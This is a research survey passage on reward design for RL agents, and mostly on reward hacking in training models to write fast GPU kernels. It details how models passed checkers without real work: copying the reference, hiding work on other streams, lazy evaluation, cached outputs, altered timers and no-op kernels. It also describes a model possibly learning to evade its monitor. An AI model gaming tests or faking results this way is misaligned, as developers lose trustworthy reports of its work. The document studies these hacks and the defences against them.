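The correct attempt with the fewest tool calls may come from an efficient route or from a guess. Either way, it passes the checker, and the formula scores every other correct attempt relative to it. The table shows the tool factor for three careful attempts under different standards.

| Calls in a correct attempt | Cheapest correct attempt uses 10 | Cheapest uses 2 | Cheapest uses 0 |
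|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.0002 | 0 |

The last column follows from ε. When C_min is 0, a single call gives an excess of 100 million, and the factor is effectively zero. Suppose five of eight attempts search and answer correctly, one guesses correctly without searching, and two fail. With a 0/1 reward, each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. With the relative cost reward, the guess gets +2.65 and the other seven attempts each get −0.38, so training discourages correct answers found by searching as much as it discourages failures.

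The gate still works as designed, because no wrong attempt outranks a correct one. But the earlier bound on lost accuracy assumed that every correct attempt keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its reward, and here a correct attempt can lose all of it. Suppose careful research is right 80% of the time and all careful attempts cost the same. If one attempt in a cohort of eight is a guess, guessing earns a higher average reward than research once it is right more than about 44% of the time. If four of the eight are guesses, the threshold falls to about 25%, because a single correct guess reduces the reward for every careful attempt to zero.

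The published runs did not collapse this way. The trained agent still made about 20 calls per GAIA question, probably because most of the training questions came from datasets built for web research, where answers given without searching are seldom right. The fine-tuning stage is also somewhat reassuring, because training on the correct attempts that used the fewest resources changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.4 points compared with training on ordinary correct attempts. The risk would be greater on questions with few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions.

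A minimum value for the tool factor would limit the damage. If correct attempts always kept at least 80% of their reward, the five searchers in the example would get about +0.48 instead of −0.38. A developer could also require several successes that used few or no tool calls before treating them as the standard, since a model will usually repeat a correct answer it knows but not one it guessed.

### A needed tool that looks unnecessary

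In *Translate-R1* (2026), a model answering questions in many languages could use a translation tool, but doing so could lower its reward. The model needed the tool for languages with little training text, but not for those with plenty. The study compared its gated reward with a flat penalty per use and with OTC, an earlier rule for efficient tool use.

| Test | Gated | Flat charge | OTC |
|---|---|---|---|
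| Question answering, well-covered languages | 80.7 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| Question answering, poorly covered languages | 74.5 | 48.7 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics, poorly covered languages | 61.2 | 51.5 | 42.2 |

The ungated rules did slightly better where the tool wasn't needed but lost 10 to 26 points where it was, so an average dominated by well-covered languages would have made them look like an improvement. Changing the penalty's strength didn't help, since every setting suppressed tool use to the same extent. A cohort-relative cost signal also failed without the gate.

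*Translate-R1* attributes the failure to penalties that discourage the tool whenever an answer without it happens to be correct. A gate on correctness alone would not prevent this, because a lucky correct answer passes the gate and avoids the penalty. OTC's reward already takes correctness into account, according to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026). The result is therefore strong evidence for limiting when a tool penalty applies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exempting wrong answers from it. *Learning When Not to Act* also warns that an agent given strong penalties early in training may stop trying tools before it has learned when they help.

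An ungated penalty can work when the designer knows how many calls a task needs. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained an agent on tasks with reference solutions and rewarded it for making the calls in the reference. That reward alone encouraged extra calls, since each one was another chance to match. The study therefore penalized calls beyond a budget of one and a half times the number in the reference, so a task with four reference calls allows six without penalty. Within the budget the penalty was zero, so the agent couldn't reduce it by skipping a necessary call. Removing the penalty lowered the aggregate score across three benchmarks by about nine points. Open-ended research has no reference count, so a developer would have to estimate the budget.

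### A five-part reward for a search agent

A self-published book by one practitioner, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives an unusually detailed record of a search agent that went wrong. It is weaker evidence than a controlled study, because many of the results come from single runs and several experiments never finished. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its first multi-part reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

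| Term | What it measures | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Word overlap with the reference answer (F1, from 0 to 1) | Adds |
| Grounding | Whether retrieved passages support the answer | Adds |
| Cost | Number of tool calls or turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Similar or repeated queries | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Malformed tool calls | Subtracts |

Of the five terms, only cost and redundancy penalized resource use. The grounding term rewarded good research habits, and the action validity term enforced a format. All five applied whether or not the answer was right.

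At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right, averaged over several datasets. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Verma dates the divergence to step 1,302, when his log records a collapse with overlong, truncated outputs, but these figures show it had begun by step 1,000. He doubled the length limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416. He concludes that the structure of the reward caused the failure. The second collapse makes the length limit an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of instability, which he also found in this agent.

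Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot and produce answers that looked well supported, but his log shows about one query per question at step 1,000. A single query incurs little search penalty, can't repeat an earlier one, and returns a passage to build an answer on, so it scores well on three of the four side terms even if the passage is the wrong one. The cost terms may therefore have contributed to the failure, but the experiments that could confirm this are incomplete. Verma paused the run without the cost term at about step 250 and had not started the run without the redundancy term.

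His repair multiplies the four side terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

R = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (side terms)

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma prefers this to a hard gate because it is smooth and keeps the reward differentiable. Training doesn't use the reward's slope, though, so the practical benefit is that cost also has some effect on the reward for partly correct answers.

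This gate also switches off the penalties for malformed calls when the answer is wrong. Later in the book, Verma recommends instead that penalties for invalid calls, unsafe actions and loops always apply, and that efficiency rewards depend on success or verified progress. That keeps some training signal on tasks the agent rarely gets right.

The comparisons between reward structures support the gate only modestly. When correctness was the only reward term, the agent made many useless searches and training collapsed by about step 600. A later run with the linear sum did not collapse, but it performed worse than the gated version. Verma also tested a gate fixed at a constant value, which performed worst. A constant gate is the same as the linear sum with smaller weights on the side terms, so the difference between those two runs must come from the weights or chance.

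The best version combined the gate with Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates on the tokens most responsible for narrowing the model's behaviour. In early tests on about 36 questions per dataset, it scored 66.7% on the TriviaQA benchmark and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions, those scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%. In two separate 500-question evaluations, the same version then averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap of 7.7 points that Verma does not explain. That gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall he attributes to reward hacking. He reports that this version ranked first in both evaluations, but he also calculates that establishing a five-point difference between two designs takes about 16 training runs of each.

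### Normalising each part separately

Verma also tried standardising each of the five terms within the cohort before combining them, to preserve information that would be lost in a single total, such as the difference between a correct but poorly supported answer and a wrong but well-supported one. None of the four versions beat the gated reward. One failed outright, one became unstable, one ran out of memory at about step 213, and one had learned nothing by about step 250.

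Standardising correctness and search use separately can make a small search penalty as important as being right. Suppose two attempts make three searches each and are correct, while two make one search each and are wrong. The standardised correctness scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the standardised scores for using fewer searches are −1, −1, +1 and +1. With equal weights, every total is zero and the agent learns nothing from these attempts, even if the original penalty was only a hundredth of a point per search.

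Verma gives a similar explanation, that the terms were correlated and scaling them separately diluted the correctness term. He calls the result a clean negative, which is too strong because two of the four versions crashed or ran out of memory. Still, the arithmetic is a good reason to avoid combining costs with correctness this way, at least without giving correctness a much larger weight.

In these failed runs, the number of turns per question became erratic and spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell, which may be a useful warning sign. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when the count exceeds about 1.5 times its usual level, though he based that threshold only on these runs.

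### Paying for fewer rounds or for less time

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) compared two units for measuring resource use in the same training setup. Their 4-billion-parameter agent used a command line to work on security tasks, and a program verified whether it succeeded. The agent had 20 rounds per task, where a round was one response from the model and all the tool calls in it.

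The basic reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure. One addition was a round bonus of up to 1 point, which shrank as the agent used more rounds. The other was a cost term of up to 0.1, which shrank as the measured time for model responses and tool calls increased. Both applied only to successful attempts, so all four rewards had a correctness gate. All four also included the same small penalty for invalid tool calls.

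Normann and colleagues trained each version for 1,000 steps from the same starting model, which succeeded 76% of the time on held-out tasks. The table shows success rates on these tasks, measured over 100 test runs per checkpoint.

| Reward | Best checkpoint, within 5 rounds | Best checkpoint, within 20 rounds | Step 1,000, within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
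| With time cost | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

At their best checkpoints, between steps 200 and 400, the four versions were almost equally reliable, and the round bonus made the agent much faster. By step 1,000, final success was lower with the bonus, at 75% compared with 83% without it, and at 79% compared with 87% when the time penalty was also present. Either difference alone could be chance. The combined result is more convincing, with 77% success with the bonus and 85% without it over 200 test runs each, but it comes from only two training runs with the bonus and two without. The four-point gain from the time penalty could easily be chance.

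Success on the training tasks stayed high under all four rewards, so the agents were not giving up correctness for speed there. Normann and colleagues suggest that agents learned a shortcut from the bonus. Agents trained with it often tried familiar solutions in the first round, before looking for evidence that they applied. This worked on the training tasks, which resembled one another, but unfamiliar systems required the agent to look first. A correctness gate can't detect this habit because the checker is applied only to the training tasks, where the shortcut succeeds.

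Counting rounds may have encouraged the shortcut, because several tool calls in one response count as a single round, so an agent can try many guesses at once without a larger penalty. The time penalty counts each call separately and includes the running time of every operation packed into a command. However, a busy server can make an efficient attempt look slow. Normann and colleagues capped the time counted for each call to limit this effect.

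The comparison can't separate the effect of the unit, rounds or time, from the effect of its weight, because the round bonus was worth ten times as much as the time penalty and the researchers did not vary either weight. Their training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the weights kept their full effect. By the earlier bound, the agent could gain reward overall while losing up to a third of its successes on the training tasks under the round bonus, but less than 5% under the time penalty. A round bonus worth 0.1 might have done little harm, and a time penalty worth 1 might have taught the agent a different shortcut.

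## Training runs that reward fast programs

Developers also penalise running time when they train models to write fast code. The usual task is to write a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The model receives a program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and writes a replacement with custom kernels in CUDA or Triton, two languages for programming GPUs. An automatic checker runs both programs on random inputs and compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. If the outputs match, the checker times both programs. The speed-up s is the original program's running time divided by the new program's, so s = 1 means no improvement.

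All the runs described here reward a program's speed only if its outputs match those of the reference program. The hacks pass this correctness gate without doing the required computation. Most of the runs use tasks from KernelBench, a public set of 250 PyTorch programs ranging from single operations to whole neural networks.

### Copying the reference

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 180 KernelBench tasks. Accepted code earned 0.3 plus its speedup over the PyTorch reference, and rejected code earned 0. Because a program can call PyTorch itself, the easiest correct answer is to copy the reference, which has a speedup of about 1 and so earns about 1.3.

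Before training, QwQ-32B produced a correct program in only 11% of its trajectories on the test tasks, even with eight turns to refine each program. Its average best speed-up was 0.08, counting failures as zero, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.11. Copying the reference program therefore earned more than ten times as much reward as a genuine attempt, without making anything faster.

In early runs with smaller models, Baronio and colleagues saw three versions of this hack:

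- The program copied the PyTorch code directly.
- The program contained a broken custom kernel and an instruction to run the PyTorch version if the kernel failed.
- The program defined a custom version, then replaced it with an empty one that inherited everything from the reference. In Python, such an empty definition does whatever the original does.

They explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, the hack may be the only attempt in its group that earns any reward. GRPO gives a lone success the same large advantage regardless of how large its reward is, so capping the speed reward would not have helped here.

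To fix this, they started from a stronger model and gave zero reward to code containing certain PyTorch modules or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". QwQ-32B still found a milder shortcut on tasks that combine several operations. It wrote custom code for the operations that need little compute and left the most demanding one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any code that used PyTorch's functional operators.

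Training raised the share of test tasks the model solved from 56% to 82% and its mean speed-up from 0.53 to 1.10, using the best result from 16 trajectories. The evaluation used the same hack checks, so these gains shouldn't come from simple copying. But the report doesn't include hack rates before and after the fixes.

Baronio and colleagues also found a flaw in KernelBench's output test. The checker ran the reference program just before the model's program, so the model's program could receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A program that computed only part of the output would then pass. They fixed this by running the model's program first.

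The Kimi k1.5 length penalty also failed in their runs. When they added it to the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model, the model stopped writing any reasoning after 10 training steps, and the training reward collapsed.

### Programs that finish after the timer stops

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to write working CUDA code and then trained it with GRPO. The reward was the speed-up, measured as a median over many timed runs. They tested each program on 1,000 random inputs because they found the usual five insufficient. The model still found several ways to make its programs appear faster than they were.

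The most common hack involved streams, which are separate queues of work that a GPU can process at the same time. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so a program could put its work on another one and the timer would stop before the work was finished. In the initial version, 82 of 250 programs did this, producing an entirely false overall speed-up of 18×. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop it, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream.

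Outside users on GitHub spotted another hack, called lazy evaluation. The program returned an object with the right shape but no computed numbers in it. The computation ran only after the timer had stopped, when the checker read the object to compare outputs. The checker now confirms, before the timer stops, that the output is an ordinary array with its own memory.

Some programs also stored earlier outputs and returned them when a new input arrived at the same memory address. This should fail when the input has changed, but the old and new answers occasionally differed by less than the permitted rounding error. Others reduced settings such as the batch size, so there was less to compute. The prompt forbids both tricks, and the report describes no dedicated test for either.

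As a more general defence, a second language model checks any program whose reward jumps sharply. It receives the three most similar cases from a growing database of known hacks. Checking only these programs is a sensible way to save compute, but a program that copies the reference and has a speed-up of 1 wouldn't trigger the check.

Li and colleagues also normalize the reward by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then clip the result to between −1.5 and +1.5. They justify the 1.5 limit by saying that a 1.5× speed-up is already significant, but the clipped reward is measured in standard deviations, not speed-ups.

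The clipping may also have little effect, because they standardise the rewards again within each cohort afterwards. If both steps use the cohort's own mean and spread, clipping lowers the fake's advantage in the earlier eight-program example from +2.60 to +2.55 and raises the best honest program's from −0.13 to +0.02. Capping the speed-up at 2 before any standardising gave the honest program +0.81. If the first step instead uses the mean and spread of all rewards in training, clipping could do more, but the report doesn't specify which mean and spread it uses.

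Programs with a speed-up above 3, or more than twice the previous record, are timed again on a different GPU of the same type. The two results must agree within 10%. This catches random timing errors, but not a program that hides its work on another stream, which would look equally fast on both GPUs.

The published model has a mean speed-up of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×. At least one very large speed-up, of 64×, was legitimate. The task was to multiply a diagonal matrix by another matrix, which only requires scaling each row of the second matrix, but the reference program carried out the full matrix multiplication. Unusual speed is a good reason to inspect a program, but it doesn't prove reward hacking.

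### Custom code that does nothing

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. Rejected code earned 0 and accepted code earned

R = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8))

where s is the speed-up over PyTorch's own compiler. The curve flattens as it approaches 1. A correct program earns at least 0.31 however slow it is, 0.55 if it matches the compiler and 0.77 if it is twice as fast.

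Tehrani and colleagues list six types of hack. In each one, PyTorch does the actual computation, so the output can be correct even though the custom kernel contributes nothing useful. They used a static check and a GPT-5 judge as defences. The static check reads the code without running it, follows every name mentioned from the program's starting point, and requires at least one of them to be a custom kernel. The judge has a list of known hacks and a label for unfamiliar ones.

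*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a run-time check that recorded which custom kernels the program launched. The table gives verdicts for both automatic checks on the six hacks, inferred from how the checks work rather than from tests.

| Hack | What the program does | Static check | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation and has no custom kernel | Catches it | Catches it |
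| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Ghost optimisation | Mentions a custom kernel in a branch that never runs | Misses it | Catches it |
| Identity kernel | Computes with PyTorch, then copies the result with a custom kernel | Misses it | Misses it |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zero or multiply by one | Misses it | Misses it |
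| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards its result | Misses it | Misses it |

The static check leaves four of the six to the judge. The run-time check leaves three, because a useless kernel still counts as a launched one. Both are better than searching for the keyword that labels a Triton kernel, because a program can include the keyword and never call the kernel. AutoTriton, an earlier model, got no reward for code without that keyword, but Liu and colleagues still found hacks in about 10% of its programs on the simplest KernelBench tasks.

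Training raised the share of test problems that GPT-5 solved correctly on its first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. Its average speed-up rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. Tehrani and colleagues say that their reward put little weight on speed, and that the trained model's average includes harder problems that the original model failed. They don't report how often each hack occurred or include a run without the detectors, so their results don't show how much the detectors mattered.

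### Caps and log scales in practice

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, trained Qwen3-32B with a speed reward of log₂ s, clipped to between −0.5 and 4, where s is the speed-up. Each doubling of speed adds one point, up to a speed-up of 16×. Liu and colleagues give accepted code a reward of 1 + s, with s capped at 3. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD GPUs, gives a reward of 0.375 × (log₂ s)² for a speed-up of at least 1, up to a cap of 1.5 points at a speed-up of 4×.

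The table compares these formulas for an honest program that runs 1.2 times as fast as the reference and a fake that appears to run 10 times as fast. The last column shows how often the fake must pass, relative to the honest program, before its average reward is higher.

| Training run | Honest, 1.2× | Fake, 10× | Rejected code | Relative pass rate the fake needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | 1.50 | 10.30 | 0 | 15% |
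| *AMDKernelVault* | 1.43 | 2.90 | 0.40 | 41% |
| Mahmud and colleagues | 0.26 | 3.32 | −2 | 43% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2.20 | 4.00 | 0 | 55% |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 60% |

The table's values for rejected code are for a program that compiles but fails every test. The table omits two smaller terms in Mahmud and colleagues' reward. Under the uncapped formula, faking can earn as much reward on average as honest work while passing only about a seventh as often. The other formulas raise that fraction to between two-fifths and three-fifths. If all accepted code earned the same reward, faking would have to pass as often as honest work.

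The high cap in Mahmud and colleagues' reward makes sense for their main task, converting sequential C programs into GPU code. Their model's average speed-up there was 11×, so a cap of 3 would have removed most of the reward for improvement. A suitable cap depends on how slow the reference program is.

These groups introduced their limits mostly to handle noisy measurements. Liu and colleagues wanted to stop rare timing errors from producing huge rewards, and Mahmud and colleagues wanted to stop outliers from dominating training. *AMDKernelVault* describes its cap as a guard that typical programs never reach, which would explain why changing it made little difference. None of these reports compares hack rates with and without a cap, so the argument that caps defend against hacking still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

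Limiting the reward for speed can also encourage a model to optimise very little. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a correct program with no speed-up earns 2.0 and one that is 20% faster earns only 2.2. During their training, the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share that were at least 20% faster levelled off after about 100 steps. The model wrote a custom kernel for a trivial operation and left the slow part alone, which they call lazy optimisation. To address this, they added rewards based on a profile of where the program spends its time.

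Mahmud and colleagues' results are hard to interpret because their reward keeps rising with speed-up until 16×, but their report describes no check for hacks. They also reward features of the code, such as its memory-access pattern, even when the code fails its tests. On KernelBench, they report an average speed-up of 6.41×, compared with 1.10× for Kevin. But their figures for Kevin and two other models are identical to ones that Baronio and colleagues published for a different set of tasks with more attempts. One of these figures is attributed to QwQ-32B in one report and Qwen3-32B in the other. The comparison therefore can't establish how much better the new reward is.

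Rewarding code that merely compiles is also risky. *AMDKernelVault* gives such code a reward of 0.4 because correct programs are rare early in training. When Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding intermediate steps like this, their model produced kernels that compiled but were often wrong.

### What failed, and which fixes repair it

The hacks exploit three different weaknesses in the checker.

| Weakness | Hacks | Typical apparent speed-up |
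|---|---|---|
| The output test was too narrow | Reusing the reference's output; returning stored answers; computing a smaller problem | Can be very large |
| The timer measured the wrong thing | Working on another stream; postponing the computation; skipping it in one mode | Can be very large |
| Nothing checked who did the work | Copying, falling back to or inheriting the reference; all six hacks in the GPT-5 list | About 1, or less |

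Liu and colleagues reported the skipped computation. PyTorch programs have a training mode, which is the default, and an evaluation mode. One of their model's programs did no real work in training mode. They now time both modes and mark a program as incorrect if it launches no custom kernel in either.

The output test can also fail because of the task. Tehrani and colleagues report that some of the original KernelBench problems could be solved by filling the output with a constant or by doing nothing. They removed these problems because a better timer would not have fixed them.

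Waiting for every stream, checking that the output exists and running the model's program before the reference all repair the checker. They correct its verdict or its measured time, so the hack no longer earns extra reward and legitimate code is unaffected. Caps, log scales and clipping only reduce the reward for a hack, without changing the verdict. They can limit the damage from hacks like those in the first two rows of the table, including undiscovered ones, but they don't help with the last row, where the apparent speed-up is too small to reach any cap.

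*MusaCoder* (2026), a system for writing kernels for Moore Threads GPUs, uses a stricter rule that treats an anomalous speed-up as a failure and gives it no positive reward. This removes the reward for extreme fakes, but it would also reject a genuine discovery such as the 64× speed-up unless someone reviews the flagged cases. Fakes just below the threshold would still earn the highest available reward.

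Keyword bans can reject honest code too. A programmer might use `try` and `except` to switch to another fast method on hardware that lacks some feature. Python's `pass` statement is a harmless placeholder for an empty block. A filter that searches the plain text would also reject a comment about the "first pass" of an algorithm.

The ban on the module torch.nn can't have worked exactly as Baronio and colleagues describe it. They say that code containing torch.nn gets zero reward, but the successful kernel in their appendix uses the module to define the program and store its weights. Their prompt allows such uses, so the real filter presumably does too.

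Banning all PyTorch operations is a bigger restriction, because the fastest program may keep PyTorch's highly tuned convolution and replace only the steps around it. Scaling the rows of a matrix takes one line of ordinary PyTorch, so a rule requiring a custom kernel would reject the simplest version of the 64× speed-up. These programs are good solutions if the developer wants fast code, but hacks if the aim is to teach a model to write kernels, because they let the model skip some or all of that work.

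The stream hack shows why fixing a measurement is usually better than banning a technique. Li and colleagues list stream management among the legitimate optimisations their model learned. A ban on extra streams would have ruled those out, whereas a timer that waits for every stream measures the time they actually save.

### Penalising or discarding suspected hacks

When no simple fix is available, a developer can use a monitor to flag suspicious attempts. One controlled benchmark compared two ways of handling flagged attempts on programming problems where the reward depended on passing tests. The model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for a correct solution and 0.5 for using the right format. The checker called a function named run_tests, and the researchers left a loophole that let a program replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

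Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models exploited it on 79% of evaluation problems. The researchers then tried a penalty, which cancelled the correctness reward for flagged attempts, and screening, which excluded flagged attempts from the update.

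With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because it never discourages any behavior. The model kept writing its own test functions in otherwise correct answers, and these answers stayed in the update because they weren't full hacks.

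With imperfect monitors, penalties still prevented hacking better than screening did. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But penalties harmed coding ability more. A false alarm under the penalty teaches the model to avoid honest code, whereas under screening it only wastes an attempt. At the same monitor accuracy, screening left coding performance about 2.3 points higher.

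The amount of hacking did not depend on the monitor's accuracy alone. A monitor that read the model's internal activations was right only 80% of the time during penalty training, yet hacking stayed at 0%. A perfect monitor with 10% of its labels deliberately flipped allowed 15% hacking on average, because one of its three runs failed. A language-model judge was right only about half the time but flagged 85–95% of the hacks. It held hacking down when used as a penalty, but two of its three runs failed when it was used for screening. Coding performance suffered in both cases. These comparisons are rough because each setting had only three runs.

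In the failed penalty run, a flagged hack kept its 0.5 points for format, and one that escaped detection earned 3.5. With 90% of hacks flagged, a hack earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. An honest attempt earned a higher average reward only on problems where it succeeded more than 10% of the time. A larger penalty would have removed the incentive to hack on the harder problems too, but would also have made each false alarm more harmful.

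Screening failed for a different reason in one run. As the monitor discarded more than half of the attempts, the hacks it missed made up most of the remainder, so they dominated the update. In the runs where hacking took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one of these runs, answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The model may have learned to evade the monitor, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

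The benchmark did not reward speed, so a hack that the monitor missed earned no more than a correct solution. When training rewards speed, a missed hack can earn more. Suppose a fake appears to run 10 times as fast, always passes the output test and gets past the monitor 10% of the time, with zero reward when caught. Under Kevin's uncapped formula, it earns 1.03 on average, and honest attempts that reach 1.2× must succeed at least 69% of the time to earn as much. Under the formula capped at 3×, the fake earns 0.40 on average, and the honest attempts need to succeed only about 18% of the time to match it.

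## Audits of speed-optimised code from finished systems

Auditors ask a finished system to make code faster and then inspect what it submits. Because they have no copy of the same model trained without a reward for speed, they can't tell which training reward caused the exploits they find. Most systems also try many programs and keep the fastest one that passes the correctness tests, which favours exploits that pass even if the model's training never rewarded speed.

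### One submission in seven

The most detailed count comes from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 problems drawn from the code of 124 AI models. The task in each problem is to write a faster version of a PyTorch program for NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The team ran its own optimising agent on every problem to get strong solutions for later entrants to beat. The paper doesn't name the language model the agent used. Several copies of the agent worked on each problem in rounds, and each round could build on any valid solution from earlier ones.

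The checker compares outputs on several sets of random inputs. Further checks for known tricks count the program's threads as it runs and confirm that the output is an ordinary array and the timing functions are unchanged. They also shift memory addresses between runs, so a program can't use an address to look up an old answer. A language model reads the code of every submission for patterns that are harder to test, such as disguised caching.

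Together, these checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of roughly 4,060.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced numerical precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden on a parallel stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Everything else | 29 | 0.7% |

(The last row assumes that each rejected submission has one reason.)

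The percentages are shares of submissions, so an agent that tries the same trick ten times adds ten to the count. The share of problems affected could be much higher or lower. Lin and colleagues had also removed problems whose wording let the agent gain speed without writing a better program, so the audit leaves out some of the easiest targets. But the checker bans all extra streams, so some of the 100 stream cases may have been honest attempts to run work in parallel.

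### Is lower precision cheating?

The largest and most debatable class of rejected programs solved a 32-bit problem in a lower precision, such as 16 bits, and converted the result back at the end. GPUs can process 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, but a 16-bit number holds about three significant decimal digits instead of about seven.

There is a good case for calling this an exploit. The output looks like a 32-bit result but is less accurate than that format implies, and someone who uses the program in a long calculation may need the missing digits. The standard 16-bit format also can't represent numbers above 65,504, so a program that works on random inputs of moderate size could fail on large ones.

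Engineers often lower the precision of neural networks deliberately, because many networks work just as well. Lin and colleagues allow this when the input and output formats match and the result stays within a tight error tolerance. The same technique can be legitimate on one problem and grounds for rejection on another. If the developer needs seven digits, the tests should require them, so that a program that falls short counts as incorrect. Without such a requirement, it is hard to blame the agent for lowering the precision.

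Without this class, the total is 330 submissions, or about 8.1%. That is a better estimate of clear-cut cheating, since "make this program faster" cannot reasonably be read to include changing the clock.

Letting the reference program use reduced precision too removes part of the problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of KernelBench, times submissions against a baseline that uses TF32, a reduced-precision format. Submissions should therefore no longer look faster just because they use TF32.

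### Times below the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench also compares each program with the fastest time the hardware should allow. A GPU can't finish before it has done the arithmetic and moved the data, so the limit is

T_limit = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

With T for the program's time and T_base for the time of the solution to beat, the score is

S = 1 / [1 + (T − T_limit) / (T_base − T_limit)]

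Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A reported time of 10 microseconds would score 5, above the scale's maximum of 1. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the program and the limit.

This is a better warning sign than a large speed-up. In their tests, a program's speed-up over PyTorch had a correlation of only 0.10 with its distance from the hardware limit. Some programs ran ten times as fast as the reference but were still more than ten times slower than the hardware allowed. A rule that flags every tenfold speed-up would include these programs, even though their times are physically possible.

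However, the limit can be wrong because the tool calculates it from the shapes of the arrays, not their values, and so can miss legitimate shortcuts. For example, the legitimate 64× speed-up in CUDA-L1, which relied on one matrix being diagonal, might beat such a limit.

The alarm also misses any fake speedup with a believable time. The median score of the agent's solutions was 0.732, which corresponds to about 68 microseconds in the example. A program that hid enough work to lower its reported time to 55 microseconds would score 0.91 without crossing the limit.

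### Sakana AI's retracted speed-ups

Exploits can appear without any training on speed, as a well-known case shows. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that prompted existing language models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to write fast CUDA programs for KernelBench. It tested and timed their programs, then showed the models up to five correct ones, sorted from slowest to fastest, before prompting them for more. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.34× across all 250 tasks and a maximum of 381×.

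Outside analysts couldn't verify the speed-ups Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the correction the company had issued by 24 February, four days after the date on its report. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the tasks themselves. Sakana AI apologised and said it had made the checker more robust.

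Before publication, the company had already discarded early results in which programs reused the output of a previous PyTorch run. Finding and fixing that exploit was little evidence that the remaining results were sound.

The follow-up paper gives an idea of how much the exploits mattered. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13×. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, the average was 1.49×. They also show fake speed-ups of 50× to 120×. Three or four fakes at 100× would be enough to account for the whole difference between the averages, so even a low rate of hacking can ruin an average. (The number of hacks could also be much larger, if most of them had small effects.)

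A few extreme values have little effect on a median, which may be why the original 1.34× looks modest beside the 381×. But anyone who picks the fastest program for a task, as an optimiser does, can still end up with one of the extreme cases.

### Hacks in ordinary software

GPU programs are short and specialised, so they may not be typical. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead takes 102 optimisation tasks from the histories of 10 software projects. An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up.

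Shetty and Jain (2025) described an automatic hack detector for the benchmark. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and a rubric for telling improvement from gaming. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict. On average, it classed 30% of the attempts by recent models as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, or about 60% of the hacks detected. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, up to 30% of attempts were hacks that passed the tests.

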